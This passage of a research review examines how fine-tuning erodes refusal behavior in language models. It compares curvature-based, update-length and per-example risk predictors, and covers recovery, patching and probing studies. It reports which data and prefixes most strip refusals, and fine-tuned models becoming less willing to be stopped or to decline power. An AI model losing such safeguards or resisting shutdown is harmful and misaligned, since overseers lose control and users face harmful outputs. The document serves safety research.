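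Springer and colleagues describe a correlation between overlap and harmfulness, but they give no coefficient, only block-by-block plots of the score. Excluding Alpaca Top 100, a score with no predictive value would rank the three damaging datasets above the three benign ones by chance one time in 20. The same result in a second model makes chance a less likely explanation, though both models were trained on the same data.

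The dataset the score missed, Alpaca Top 100, is the most informative of the seven because forecasters most need help with data that doesn't look dangerous. It looks like any other sample of Alpaca, yet it raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for the random sample. The score did work on the financial and medical sets, but those contain bad advice, so a developer could spot the danger by reading them.

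GSM8K may be a second failed prediction. Full fine-tuning on it raised the Qwen model's harmfulness by 2.18 points, about four-fifths of the rise from Pure Bad. If GSM8K's overlap score was as low as the description of the benign sets implies, the score badly underestimated the damage.

Springer and colleagues also don't compare the overlap score with the length of the update, although they had the updates to do so. The overlap score grows with the square of the length, so a longer update scores higher even if its direction is no worse. A hundred pieces of bad medical advice probably move the weights a long way because they push in similar directions, while the pushes from a hundred assorted Alpaca instructions partly cancel out. Length alone might have produced the same separation and the same miss.

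For LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness, even though harmfulness varied most in the Llama models trained with LoRA, from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher a poor predictor. But the quadratic formula applies to any small enough update, however training produced it. If LoRA made the formula fail, it probably did so by moving the weights too far for the approximation to hold. Errors in the projection could also explain the result.

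Springer and colleagues say the method needs only the fine-tuning dataset and Fisher information computed in advance. But the formula uses the final weight change, so the model has to be fine-tuned first. They therefore tested a way to audit a fine-tuned model without asking it harmful questions.

### A nearly perfect fit

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, reports a much closer match. They used the same quadratic formula on Llama-3-8B across 30 tasks and found an R² of 0.991 between predicted and actual degradation, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also report an R² of 0.887 for the diagonal Fisher "vs. full Fisher". That figure seems to describe how well the diagonal reproduces the full matrix's results, so it may not measure how well the diagonal predicts damage.

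The abstract doesn't define "actual degradation", and the meaning of the result depends on how it was measured. If Batra and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model after short updates, Taylor's theorem guarantees a nearly perfect fit. That fit would confirm that they computed the Fisher accurately, but it would be little evidence about refusals. If they measured how many harmful requests the model answered, the result would be remarkable, because refusals tend to hold steady and then collapse.

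The abstract also doesn't mention held-out tasks. That matters less than it would for a fitted model, since the formula has no free parameters, but it would matter if Batra and colleagues had fitted a scale factor or chosen the size of the updates after seeing the results.

A high R² can also come from a wide range of update sizes. If the longest of the 30 updates was ten times as long as the shortest, the predicted damage would vary about a hundredfold from length alone. Squared length might then fit almost as well as the curvature score. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network, weighting the update by the Fisher did no better than a measure that ignored curvature.

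### How far simpler measures get

In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well update length alone predicts forgetting of ordinary skills. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks, using four training strategies, and measured how far accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. The rank correlation between update length and forgetting had an absolute value of 0.48. Update length is a useful baseline because computing it takes no data and almost no time.

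The paper's own measure, geometry conflict, had a correlation of 0.59 with forgetting. It compares the directions that an update changes most with those that earlier training changed most, and it doesn't use the curvature of any loss. The score is 0 for two updates with identical geometry and 1 for two with no directions in common. It also depends partly on length, so two updates in the same direction score 0.4 if one is three times as long as the other. The correlation with forgetting rose from 0.16 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.86 at 14 billion.

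Forgetting increased as the new update had less in common with earlier training. The overlap score is based on almost the opposite assumption, that damage increases as an update overlaps more with the directions an old behavior depends on. Both can be true, because training can move the weights far along directions where the old loss is flat. But a forecaster can't assume that an update in unfamiliar directions is safe.

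Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, found the same sign in LoRA when predicting forgetting from the smallest angle between the gradient subspaces of two tasks. On synthetic tasks with chosen angles, forgetting rose with the angle, with a correlation of 0.994. On pairs of real image tasks, the correlation was −0.507. Steele attributes the reversal to task difficulty and gets a correlation of 0.525 by analyzing each layer separately. Even so, the synthetic result was a poor guide to the results on real data.

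The best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network was the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new training data. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) checked whether this holds for language models. They taught two models new facts from synthetic news stories and from biomedical documents, using six training methods for each combination of model and dataset. They correlated the divergence with how much two other skills declined.

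| Model | Training data | Correlation with loss of instruction following | Correlation with loss of math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With only six runs, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and none of these comes close. The biomedical data also caused less forgetting overall, so there was less to predict. The experiment did not reproduce the toy result, but it is too small to refute it. In the same models, the skills that post-training had improved most tended to decline most, but this is more relevant to differences between behaviors than to differences between runs.

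### Forecasts before training

To forecast from data alone, someone has to predict the update as well as its cost. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, do both in a single formula. They assume that the model's outputs change in proportion to its weights, that training minimizes squared error, and that it runs until it converges. The change in the outputs on old examples is then

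change = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Here r_B is the model's error on the new examples before training, and λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. K_BB contains the dot products between the gradients of the outputs on new examples, and K_AB contains the dot products between those gradients and the gradients of the outputs on old examples. Both matrices are computed at the starting weights. The formula gives the change in the old outputs caused by the smallest weight update that fits the new data.

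In a hypothetical model with two weights, the gradient of an old output is (10, 0), so the output depends strongly on the first weight and not at all on the second. The gradient of a new output is (0.1, 1), and the new task requires raising that output by 1. With no penalty, the smallest update that achieves this is about (0.099, 0.99). Only 1% of the update's squared length lies along the first weight, which is the sharp direction, yet the old output rises by 0.99, almost as much as the new one.

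This is closely related to the overlap score. With squared error, the squared length of the predicted change equals ΔᵀFΔ up to a constant, so Hidekel and Raviv in effect use a predicted update where Springer and colleagues use the completed one.

The assumptions behind Hidekel and Raviv's formula hold exactly when training changes only a final linear layer. In two image models trained this way, the predicted and actual changes pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) also finds that a quadratic formula for forgetting is exact when the features are frozen. For LoRA and full fine-tuning, Hidekel and Raviv's formula is only a local approximation.

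The size of K_BB is another obstacle for language models. It has a row for every output on every new example, and a language model outputs a score for every vocabulary entry for each word. For 100 answers of 100 words each and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 1.28 billion rows. A forecaster would have to restrict the calculation to a few words, such as the first word of each answer.

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) shows how a locally accurate model can still give bad forecasts. Su and Zhang fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA and tracked 64 facts that each model should keep. For each fact, they measured the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. They nudged the weights in eight directions, replayed the training and recorded how each margin changed.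 They then used these measurements to predict the effects of new nudges, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects.

Su and Zhang then tested five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on this model, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the measurements. Any forecast based on local curvature runs the same risk that the weights will move beyond the range where the measurements were validated.

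Su and Zhang had more success with a weaker kind of forecast, an upper limit on the chance that a run makes the model forget a given fact:

chance ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) ).

Here a is the fact's distance from the boundary where the model gets it wrong, V measures the expected random variation in the margin, and c limits how far one step can move the margin. R measures how much the margin's sensitivity to the weights changes during training. The bound applies only if R is smaller than a.

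When a is 1, V is 0.05 and c is 0.1, the chance of forgetting is at most 1.5% if R is 0.2. If R is 0.9, the bound rises to 91%, which is almost no guarantee. The complete bound held in all 112 conditions. A version that ignored R failed in 14 of them, and for every fact on which it failed, R was at least as large as a. The forecast was therefore reliable only where the local geometry stayed fairly stable, which Su and Zhang could check in advance.

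However, the check takes a lot of computing. It requires a complete reference run on the new data, then many replays of that run, and the total computation grows as the square of the number of steps. The bound also covers only facts the model retained after the reference run, and it estimates whether the model would still retain them if the same data came in a different order. Su and Zhang used plain stochastic gradient descent for the new task. Most developers use Adam or a close variant, and under Adam the response to a nudge stopped being proportional to the nudge's size after about ten steps.

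### Scoring individual examples

The strongest forecasts for safety come from a method that doesn't use curvature. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful examples and another on preferred safe answers. The weight changes from these two runs defined a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. For each training example, they calculated the update from a single gradient step and scaled it to the same length in every weight matrix. The risk score is how far this update moves along the danger direction minus how far it moves along the safety direction.

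They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by risk, drew five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each group with LoRA. They did the same with five existing ranking methods. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen3-8B on Dolly with four of these rankings.

| Ranking method | Riskiest group | Second | Middle | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
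| Danger minus safety | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Activations in safety-sensitive layers | 84% | 71% | 13% | 19% | 1% |
| Reward model that scores the text | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Gradient outliers | 48% | 35% | 7% | 36% | 21% |

The new score ranked all five groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. The older methods did so in 2 of 30. The gap between the riskiest and safest groups averaged 50 points for the new score and 44 for the reward model, so the reward model can find much of the risk from the text alone. The reward model was less reliable in the middle of the ranking.

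Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also ordered the groups correctly for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the scores work partly because they reflect properties of the data, since a score that depended mainly on the sharp directions of one model's weights would have no obvious reason to transfer to a different model family.

Two preparatory steps improved the method's results. Without the scaling, examples with short answers got high scores whether or not they were dangerous, and the gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly fell from 69 points to 13. Wang and colleagues also computed gradients at weights where safety was especially sensitive to small changes, including checkpoints from earlier fine-tuning. At less sensitive weights, the gap was 37 points.

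These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, whose models lost most of their refusals even after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least gradient conflict. The training settings may explain the difference. When Wang and colleagues tried their score with full fine-tuning, they used a tenth of Guo and colleagues' learning rate, and even the riskiest group of examples brought the attack success rate to only 11%. Nobody has tested Wang and colleagues' ranking under settings where almost any data removes most refusals.

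### Warnings during training

Most of Qwen3-8B's drift along the danger direction came before its safety collapsed, so a developer watching the drift would have had time to stop the run. Llama-3.1-8B's safety declined more evenly during fine-tuning on Alpaca, so a developer would have had less warning.

Choosing the drift threshold for such an alarm would be hard. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 Alpaca examples, the drift reached about 8 and the safety score ended at 3.8. With 50,000 examples, the drift reached about 12 and the score fell to −0.3. An alarm would have to go off at a drift between about 8 and 12, and the right threshold might differ for another dataset or model. Wang and colleagues didn't test a stopping rule.

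Springer and colleagues propose a curvature warning that would track how far the weights have moved into the safety-sensitive subspace. They also suggest estimating the coupling term from their Alignment Instability Condition before training, but they tested neither idea.

Any warning signal should be compared with measuring refusals directly. The refusal margin that Guo and colleagues used requires only the model's scores for the first word of its answer. Checking it on 100 harmful requests after each of 25 updates would take 2,500 short passes through the model, without computing the Fisher or training a harmful copy. The margin can also shrink while the model still refuses every request, so it could give a warning before the attack success rate rises.

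### Comparisons on safety behaviors

Most of these predictors have published results only for ordinary skills or facts, not for refusals. These include geometry conflict, Steele's angles, Hidekel and Raviv's formula, Su and Zhang's bounds, and the KL divergence on training data. Su and Zhang's method could probably carry over to refusals because their margins resemble refusal margins, but a refusal can be worded in many ways, while each of their facts had four possible answers.

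On safety, Wang and colleagues compared their risk score with five other ways of ranking examples, and none of the six uses the Fisher. Springer and colleagues did not compare the overlap score with any other predictor. The two experiments also address different problems. A risk score ranks examples within one dataset, while a developer choosing between a math dataset and a medical one needs to compare whole runs. No published experiment has ranked the same set of safety-damaging runs by curvature, update length and example risk, so there is no evidence yet that weighting an update by curvature predicts lost refusals better than measuring its length.

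## Can curvature tell which behaviors go first?

A forecaster can also rank the behaviors that a given fine-tuning run might damage. A developer could use this ranking to decide which refusals to test first. No published study has ranked several safety behaviors by curvature and then checked the order in which fine-tuning erased them. The closest studies compare refusal with other skills, or compare refusals trained in different ways.

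### What a ranking needs

Each behavior needs its own Fisher matrix, estimated from its own prompts, which the quadratic formula then uses to predict that behavior's loss. A behavior can survive even when its loss curves very sharply in some directions, because the fine-tuning update doesn't move the weights in those directions.

In a hypothetical model with two weights, the loss for refusing malware requests has a curvature of 100 along the first weight, and the loss for refusing fraud requests has a curvature of 1 along the second. Each loss has zero curvature along the other weight.

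| Update | Loss of malware refusals | Loss of fraud refusals |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 0.005 nats | 0.5 nats |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 2 nats | 0.005 nats |

The malware refusals are a hundred times as sharp, but the first update damages them only a hundredth as much. Someone who had only the two Fisher matrices would predict more damage to the malware refusals from both updates, and would be wrong about the first. Gradient updates tend to favor sharp directions, as the image-classifier experiments showed, so sharpness alone may be somewhat informative. But those experiments measured the overlap with one old task at a time, and a ranking depends on how the overlap differs between behaviors.

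The starting margin matters too, because a refusal that is barely more likely than compliance flips after a small drop in log-probability. Answer length also complicates comparisons between behaviors. The drop adds up over the words of an answer, so it can be larger for a behavior with 200-word answers than for one with ten-word refusals, even if each word changes less. Dividing by length can instead understate the change in long refusals, because the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses and the rest have little effect.

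Errors in the quadratic formula can also change the predicted order. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared the formula's prediction, computed from the actual update, with the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning. The formula usually overestimated the loss, and by more at higher fine-tuning learning rates. For very confident refusals, it can underestimate the loss instead. Someone comparing refusals with general language ability could therefore rank them wrongly even if both Fisher matrices were exact.

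### Refusal against science and news

Guo and colleagues compared refusal with two other abilities. They trained separate copies of each model on science questions (SciQ) and on questions about news articles (MUSE-News), then fine-tuned every copy on 100 Alpaca examples. The table gives accuracy for science, a word-overlap score for news, and, for refusal, the share of harmful requests that the Align-10k models answered safely.

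| Ability | Model | As released | After training on the ability | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama | 93.8 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Refusal | Qwen | 92.7 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Science | Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science | Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News | Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News | Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Refusal clearly goes first. This order agrees with one curvature measurement, since safety curvature was more concentrated than science curvature in the released Llama model. However, Guo and colleagues compared the shapes of the two spectra, not their heights, which the loss in nats depends on. The agreement could also be chance, because a measure with no predictive value would put two abilities in the right order half the time.

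The comparison is also uneven. Training on science questions barely changed the science scores, and lowered Llama's, so those models already had the knowledge. Most of the table therefore compares refusal, which models learn late, with abilities they probably learned in pretraining. The exception is Qwen's news score, which rose by 7.3 points with training and fell by only 1.5 after the Alpaca examples. That is a single result, but it suggests that learning something late doesn't by itself make it fragile.

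### Uniform answers

Some of the difference between behaviors may come from how much their answers vary. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this with refusal in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or a cleaned version of Alpaca. At the same level of safety, models that had learned from more uniform answers lost safety faster on both datasets.

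Huang and colleagues' theory describes a "rebound force" that pulls a model away from what it has just learned. In the simplest version, this force grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of the words in the safe answers. For the opening word, the sum is 1 if every safe answer starts with the same word and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. They didn't measure the force directly, which they say is intractable in a large model.

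Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, ran a similar comparison on three base models. They trained each model on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, which they paired with either stock refusals or answers that explained the harm in that request. Then they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests.

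| Model | Safe answers used in training | Before benign fine-tuning | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

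The models trained on explanations ended up safer in every case than those trained on stock refusals, but they had also started safer. Only Llama kept clearly more of its safety when trained on explanations, and Qwen lost slightly more. Zhang and colleagues overstate these results when they describe the explanations as more durable.

They also measured gradients in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. The gradient for stock refusals was eight times as long as for explanations (58.6 against 7.3), so its square, which the empirical Fisher uses, was about 64 times as large. An arbitrary fixed sentence gave a gradient almost as long as the refusals did (54.4). This supports the suspicion that some of the sharpness attributed to safety comes from repeating the same text. But the gradients were measured on a model that hadn't yet learned the new answers, so they don't measure the curvature around a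 safety-trained model.

Zhang and colleagues tried perplexity as a predictor, which takes less computation than curvature because it needs no gradients. It measures how improbable the safety-trained model's answers are under the original model. Within each of the three settings, higher perplexity correlated with a larger later loss of safety (0.49 to 0.67). The correlation fell to 0.28 when they pooled the results, so perplexity is a weak guide across models. Still, a curvature ranking would have to predict the loss better than perplexity does to justify the extra computation.

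*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, comes closest to connecting curvature with how easily training undoes a learned behavior. It fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on mixtures of new data and pretraining data, then trains it on pretraining data alone. It splits the effect of each second-phase step on the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term. As the share of new data in the original mixture rose, the curvature term became more important, and sharpness along the direction of the reversing update increased steadily.

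The loss curves more sharply along the direction that undoes a behavior when that behavior is less diluted. This link is real, but the experiments compared versions of one behavior rather than different behaviors, and measuring the curvature requires having the update that reverses the behavior. Training on pretraining data also differs from training on Alpaca, whose updates may point in a different direction.

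### Drifting back to pretraining

If later training generally pulls a model back toward its pretrained state, a forecaster could guess the direction of the update in advance. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

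The theorem applies to a model trained on all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and uses none of the older data, so the theorem doesn't directly describe it.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but were less safe than the others after this adversarial fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found the opposite with benign fine-tuning. Their models trained on 10,000 safety examples kept more refusals than those trained on 256.

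Another experiment suggests that safety isn't especially elastic. Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a model, then trained each checkpoint on answers from the others. Training backward, toward an earlier checkpoint, always gave a lower loss than training forward. Averaged over their three models, the gap was 0.039 for Alpaca and 0.014 for safety data. If the gap measures the pull toward pretraining, that pull was stronger for ordinary instruction following than for safety.

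In the quadratic formula, elasticity is a claim about Δ, the direction in which training moves the weights, while curvature determines how much that movement weakens each behavior. Elasticity alone would rank behaviors by how much data trained them, so it can't rank one refusal above another if both were trained on the same amount.

Results on safety training during pretraining are mixed. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models with safety built into pretraining became only slightly less safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics, while models made safe by instruction tuning alone lost much more safety. Elasticity would explain this, because the models would drift back toward a pretrained state that was already safe. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models given further benign training after post-training did not return to the level of alignment they had at the end of pretraining.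 Pretraining might also leave behaviors in flatter directions, but neither paper tests that.

### Gradient size in a toy model

A small preregistered experiment compared an ordinary skill with refusal in a toy transformer. The experimenter trained both into the model and then trained it on an unrelated task with three random seeds. The gradient had a length of about 0.06 for the skill and about 0.0002 for refusal. Accuracy on the skill dropped below 90% within 20 steps, while refusal lasted much longer.

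An empirical Fisher would predict this order, but it is the reverse of what happens in real chat models. However, the preregistered prediction was about whether an alarm would go off before each behavior failed, and the experimenter brought in gradient size afterwards to explain the result. Refusal collapsed at step 210 with one seed, 300 with another and 2,000 with the third, so even a correct ranking may be of little use for predicting how long a behavior will last.

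### Comparing safety behaviors

A few studies have measured several safety behaviors before and after the same fine-tuning, but did not estimate their curvature. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 pieces of medical advice. One version of the advice was correct, and another was subtly harmful and so counts as adversarial. The model reasoned before it answered.

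| Behavior | Before | After correct advice | After harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines power or resources it doesn't need | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Refusal fell most in both runs. But Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than 11 points, so the 8.5-point fall after correct advice may be due to chance.

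How much of a behavior fine-tuning erases also depends on whether reasoning is switched on when the model runs. With reasoning on, a model fine-tuned on advice that was three-quarters harmful declined extra power about 1 percentage point less often than one fine-tuned on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a 30-point difference. Fisher information estimated in one mode could therefore rank behaviors wrongly for the other.

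*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and refusal of 296 harmful requests at the same checkpoints. Refusal didn't consistently change with sycophancy when training pushed sycophancy up or down. This suggests the two behaviors are sensitive to partly different directions, as a curvature ranking would require. Kaplan also cites *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) as evidence that long benign fine-tuning weakens resistance to sycophancy. That paper tracks seven traits through a model's internal activations but warns against reading them as separate measures of behavior, so they can't show the order in which behaviors are lost.

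Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmless requests separately from its refusal of harmful ones. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless questions that sound sensitive. Models with the paper's own protection against harmful fine-tuning then refused harmless requests less often but still often refused harmful ones. Guo and colleagues worked mainly in English, and there is no comparable test of curvature for honesty or for refusal in other languages.

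The order in which fine-tuning erases safety behaviors is most consistent when the behaviors are refusals of different kinds of harmful request. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) fine-tuned newer Llama and Qwen models for reasoning and for medical assistance. Harmful answers increased in all eleven categories of the HEx-PHI benchmark, and most of all in malware, fraud and political campaigning. These are three of the four categories that Qi and colleagues had found weakest in older models. Three categories picked at random would all be among those four about one time in 40.

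An order that persists across model families may come from uneven training data, as Qi and colleagues suspected. It may also come from the requests, because both papers used the same benchmark and a request for campaign material looks much like an ordinary writing task. Nobody has estimated Fisher information separately for each category. A forecaster could already predict much of the order by copying it from the earlier paper.

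## Are the lost behaviors erased or only overridden?

After benign fine-tuning, a model may answer a harmful request because it no longer recognizes the request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and complies anyway. A curvature score can't distinguish the two, since it predicts only how far the output probabilities will move.

Suppose a model detects harm with strength a and turns that detection into a refusal with strength b, so the refusal logit is a × b. If both start at 3, the logit is 9, and the Fisher has the same curvature along a as along b. Setting a to zero erases the detection, while setting b to zero keeps the detection but stops it from affecting the answer. The logit falls to zero either way, and the quadratic formula predicts the same loss for both.

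A forecast of which refusals will be lost is more useful if fine-tuning erases them than if it only overrides them. A developer can easily restore overridden refusals after the run, but has to repeat the safety training to recover erased ones.

### Recovery from a few examples

Guo and colleagues took models whose refusals had collapsed after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples and trained them on ten safety examples. The attack success rate returned to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

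The recovery runs also involved little training. Ten examples, in batches of eight over five passes, give only ten updates, at a fifth of the benign run's learning rate. If the optimizer was Adam, no weight moved much more than 0.0001, compared with up to about 0.00125 in the benign run. Recovery therefore probably moved the weights to a nearby point where the model refuses again, rather than back to their values before the benign run.

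Restoring the refusals did not restore other abilities. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples had cut the MMLU score of the Llama Align-256 model from 66.5% to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and recovery raised it only to 32.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, recovery lowered the scores of the Align-10k models by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen, although Guo and colleagues call the changes "remarkably minimal" in their appendix. They didn't report whether the recovered models also refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refuses everything would also have an ASR of 0%.

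Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained on a single example for ten passes. They selected one request, about bypassing security checks, from 256 candidates and paired it with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows ASR for models first fine-tuned on SamSum, the benign set of dialogue summaries.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SamSum | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
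| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The models kept almost all their summarizing skill, and all three ended up with a lower attack success rate than they started with. The same happened after fine-tuning on school math and after adversarial fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. If the example had only uncovered an overridden behavior, the rate should have returned to its original level. The lower rate suggests that the example taught the models to refuse some requests they had previously answered.

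### Starting the answer with an apology

Some refusals come back without any training. When Guo and colleagues forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.12% for the fine-tuned Llama Align-10k model and from 85.7% to 34.85% for Align-256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

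However, an apology at the start of a chatbot's answer usually leads to a refusal, whatever the question was, so a model could refuse after the apology without having recognized any harm. Guo and colleagues don't report testing the same prefix with harmless requests. If the model refused those as well, the prefix would be causing the refusals.

Opening words can also push a model strongly toward harmful answers. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, forced answers to begin with four words or word pieces that don't form a refusal. Before any further fine-tuning, the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.4% of requests normally and 47.4% with these openings.

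### Looking inside the layers

A transformer passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from layer to layer at each word position. The logit lens converts the hidden state after an intermediate layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. Guo and colleagues used it to track the scores of refusal and compliance words just before the first word of an answer.

In the safety-trained model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After benign fine-tuning it still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal margin never became positive. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives but the compliance signal outweighs it. Their results fit that conclusion, but they plot only harmful prompts. If the refusal score also grows on harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, its growth is weak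 evidence that the model has detected harm.

Guo and colleagues then used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one model into another and measuring the effect on the output. Copying the safety-trained model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative. They take this as evidence that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

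A last-layer patch can't support that conclusion. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to word scores follow the last layer, so the patch replaces nearly everything that determines the first word. It would restore almost the whole margin even if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer. The 96.9% shows that the final conversion still works much as it did before fine-tuning.

Patches at earlier layers are more informative because the copied state still has to pass through the fine-tuned layers above. Guo and colleagues found that these patches restored less, which would suggest damage in the late layers, where they also measured the rise in curvature. But they patched only one word position, so the layers above could still use the fine-tuned model's states at every other position in the prompt. This may have weakened the effect of the early patches.

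In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) patched every position and repeated the patch for each new word of the answer. Their Llama-3.1-8B models had stopped refusing after adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 harmful examples. Patching layer 12 of 32 restored almost no refusals, but patching layer 15 brought the refusal rate to between 77% and 91%, not far below the 92% to 96% from patching near the end. Although fine-tuning had also changed the upper layers, they could still produce a refusal when they received a healthy state from the layers below.

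The two studies therefore locate the damage in different layers. This may be because full fine-tuning on benign data affects different layers than LoRA on harmful data does. Running the complete patch on Guo and colleagues' models would show whether the late layers are responsible for the damage there.

### Recognizing harm without safety training

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the safety-trained model's hidden states and applied it unchanged to those of the fine-tuned models. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama, the AUROC was still between 0.892 and 0.997.

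The ability to recognize harmful prompts appears to survive harmful fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that anything from safety training survived, because most of that ability comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models that had never had safety training, and those probes scored 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. A classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84.

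Fine-tuning does shift the representations. At the probe's original cutoff, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests because fine-tuning had moved the scores of all prompts together. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a related change. Adversarial fine-tuning rotated the internal directions associated with harmfulness by 54.4° on average, and the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 in five models.

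On this evidence, safety training mainly adds a link from recognizing harm to refusing. Guo and colleagues take a similar view, that safety training routes existing representations to a refusal. This leaves open whether fine-tuning weakens or destroys the link.

### The shape of the loss on harmful text

Bach and colleagues argue from loss curvature that safety behaviors survive fine-tuning. They moved the weights of Llama-3-8B along two directions derived from gradients and computed the loss at each point of a 20-by-20 grid, before and after fine-tuning. At each point, they added up the curvature along the two directions. They then defined the structural difference as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two grids of curvature values. It was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data from Alpaca. With LoRA, it was 12.79% and 71.98%, respectively.

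Correlation ignores scale, so the structural difference would have been zero even if fine-tuning had multiplied every curvature by 11.2. The result therefore doesn't rule out a large change in the model's sensitivity. It also covers only two directions out of billions.

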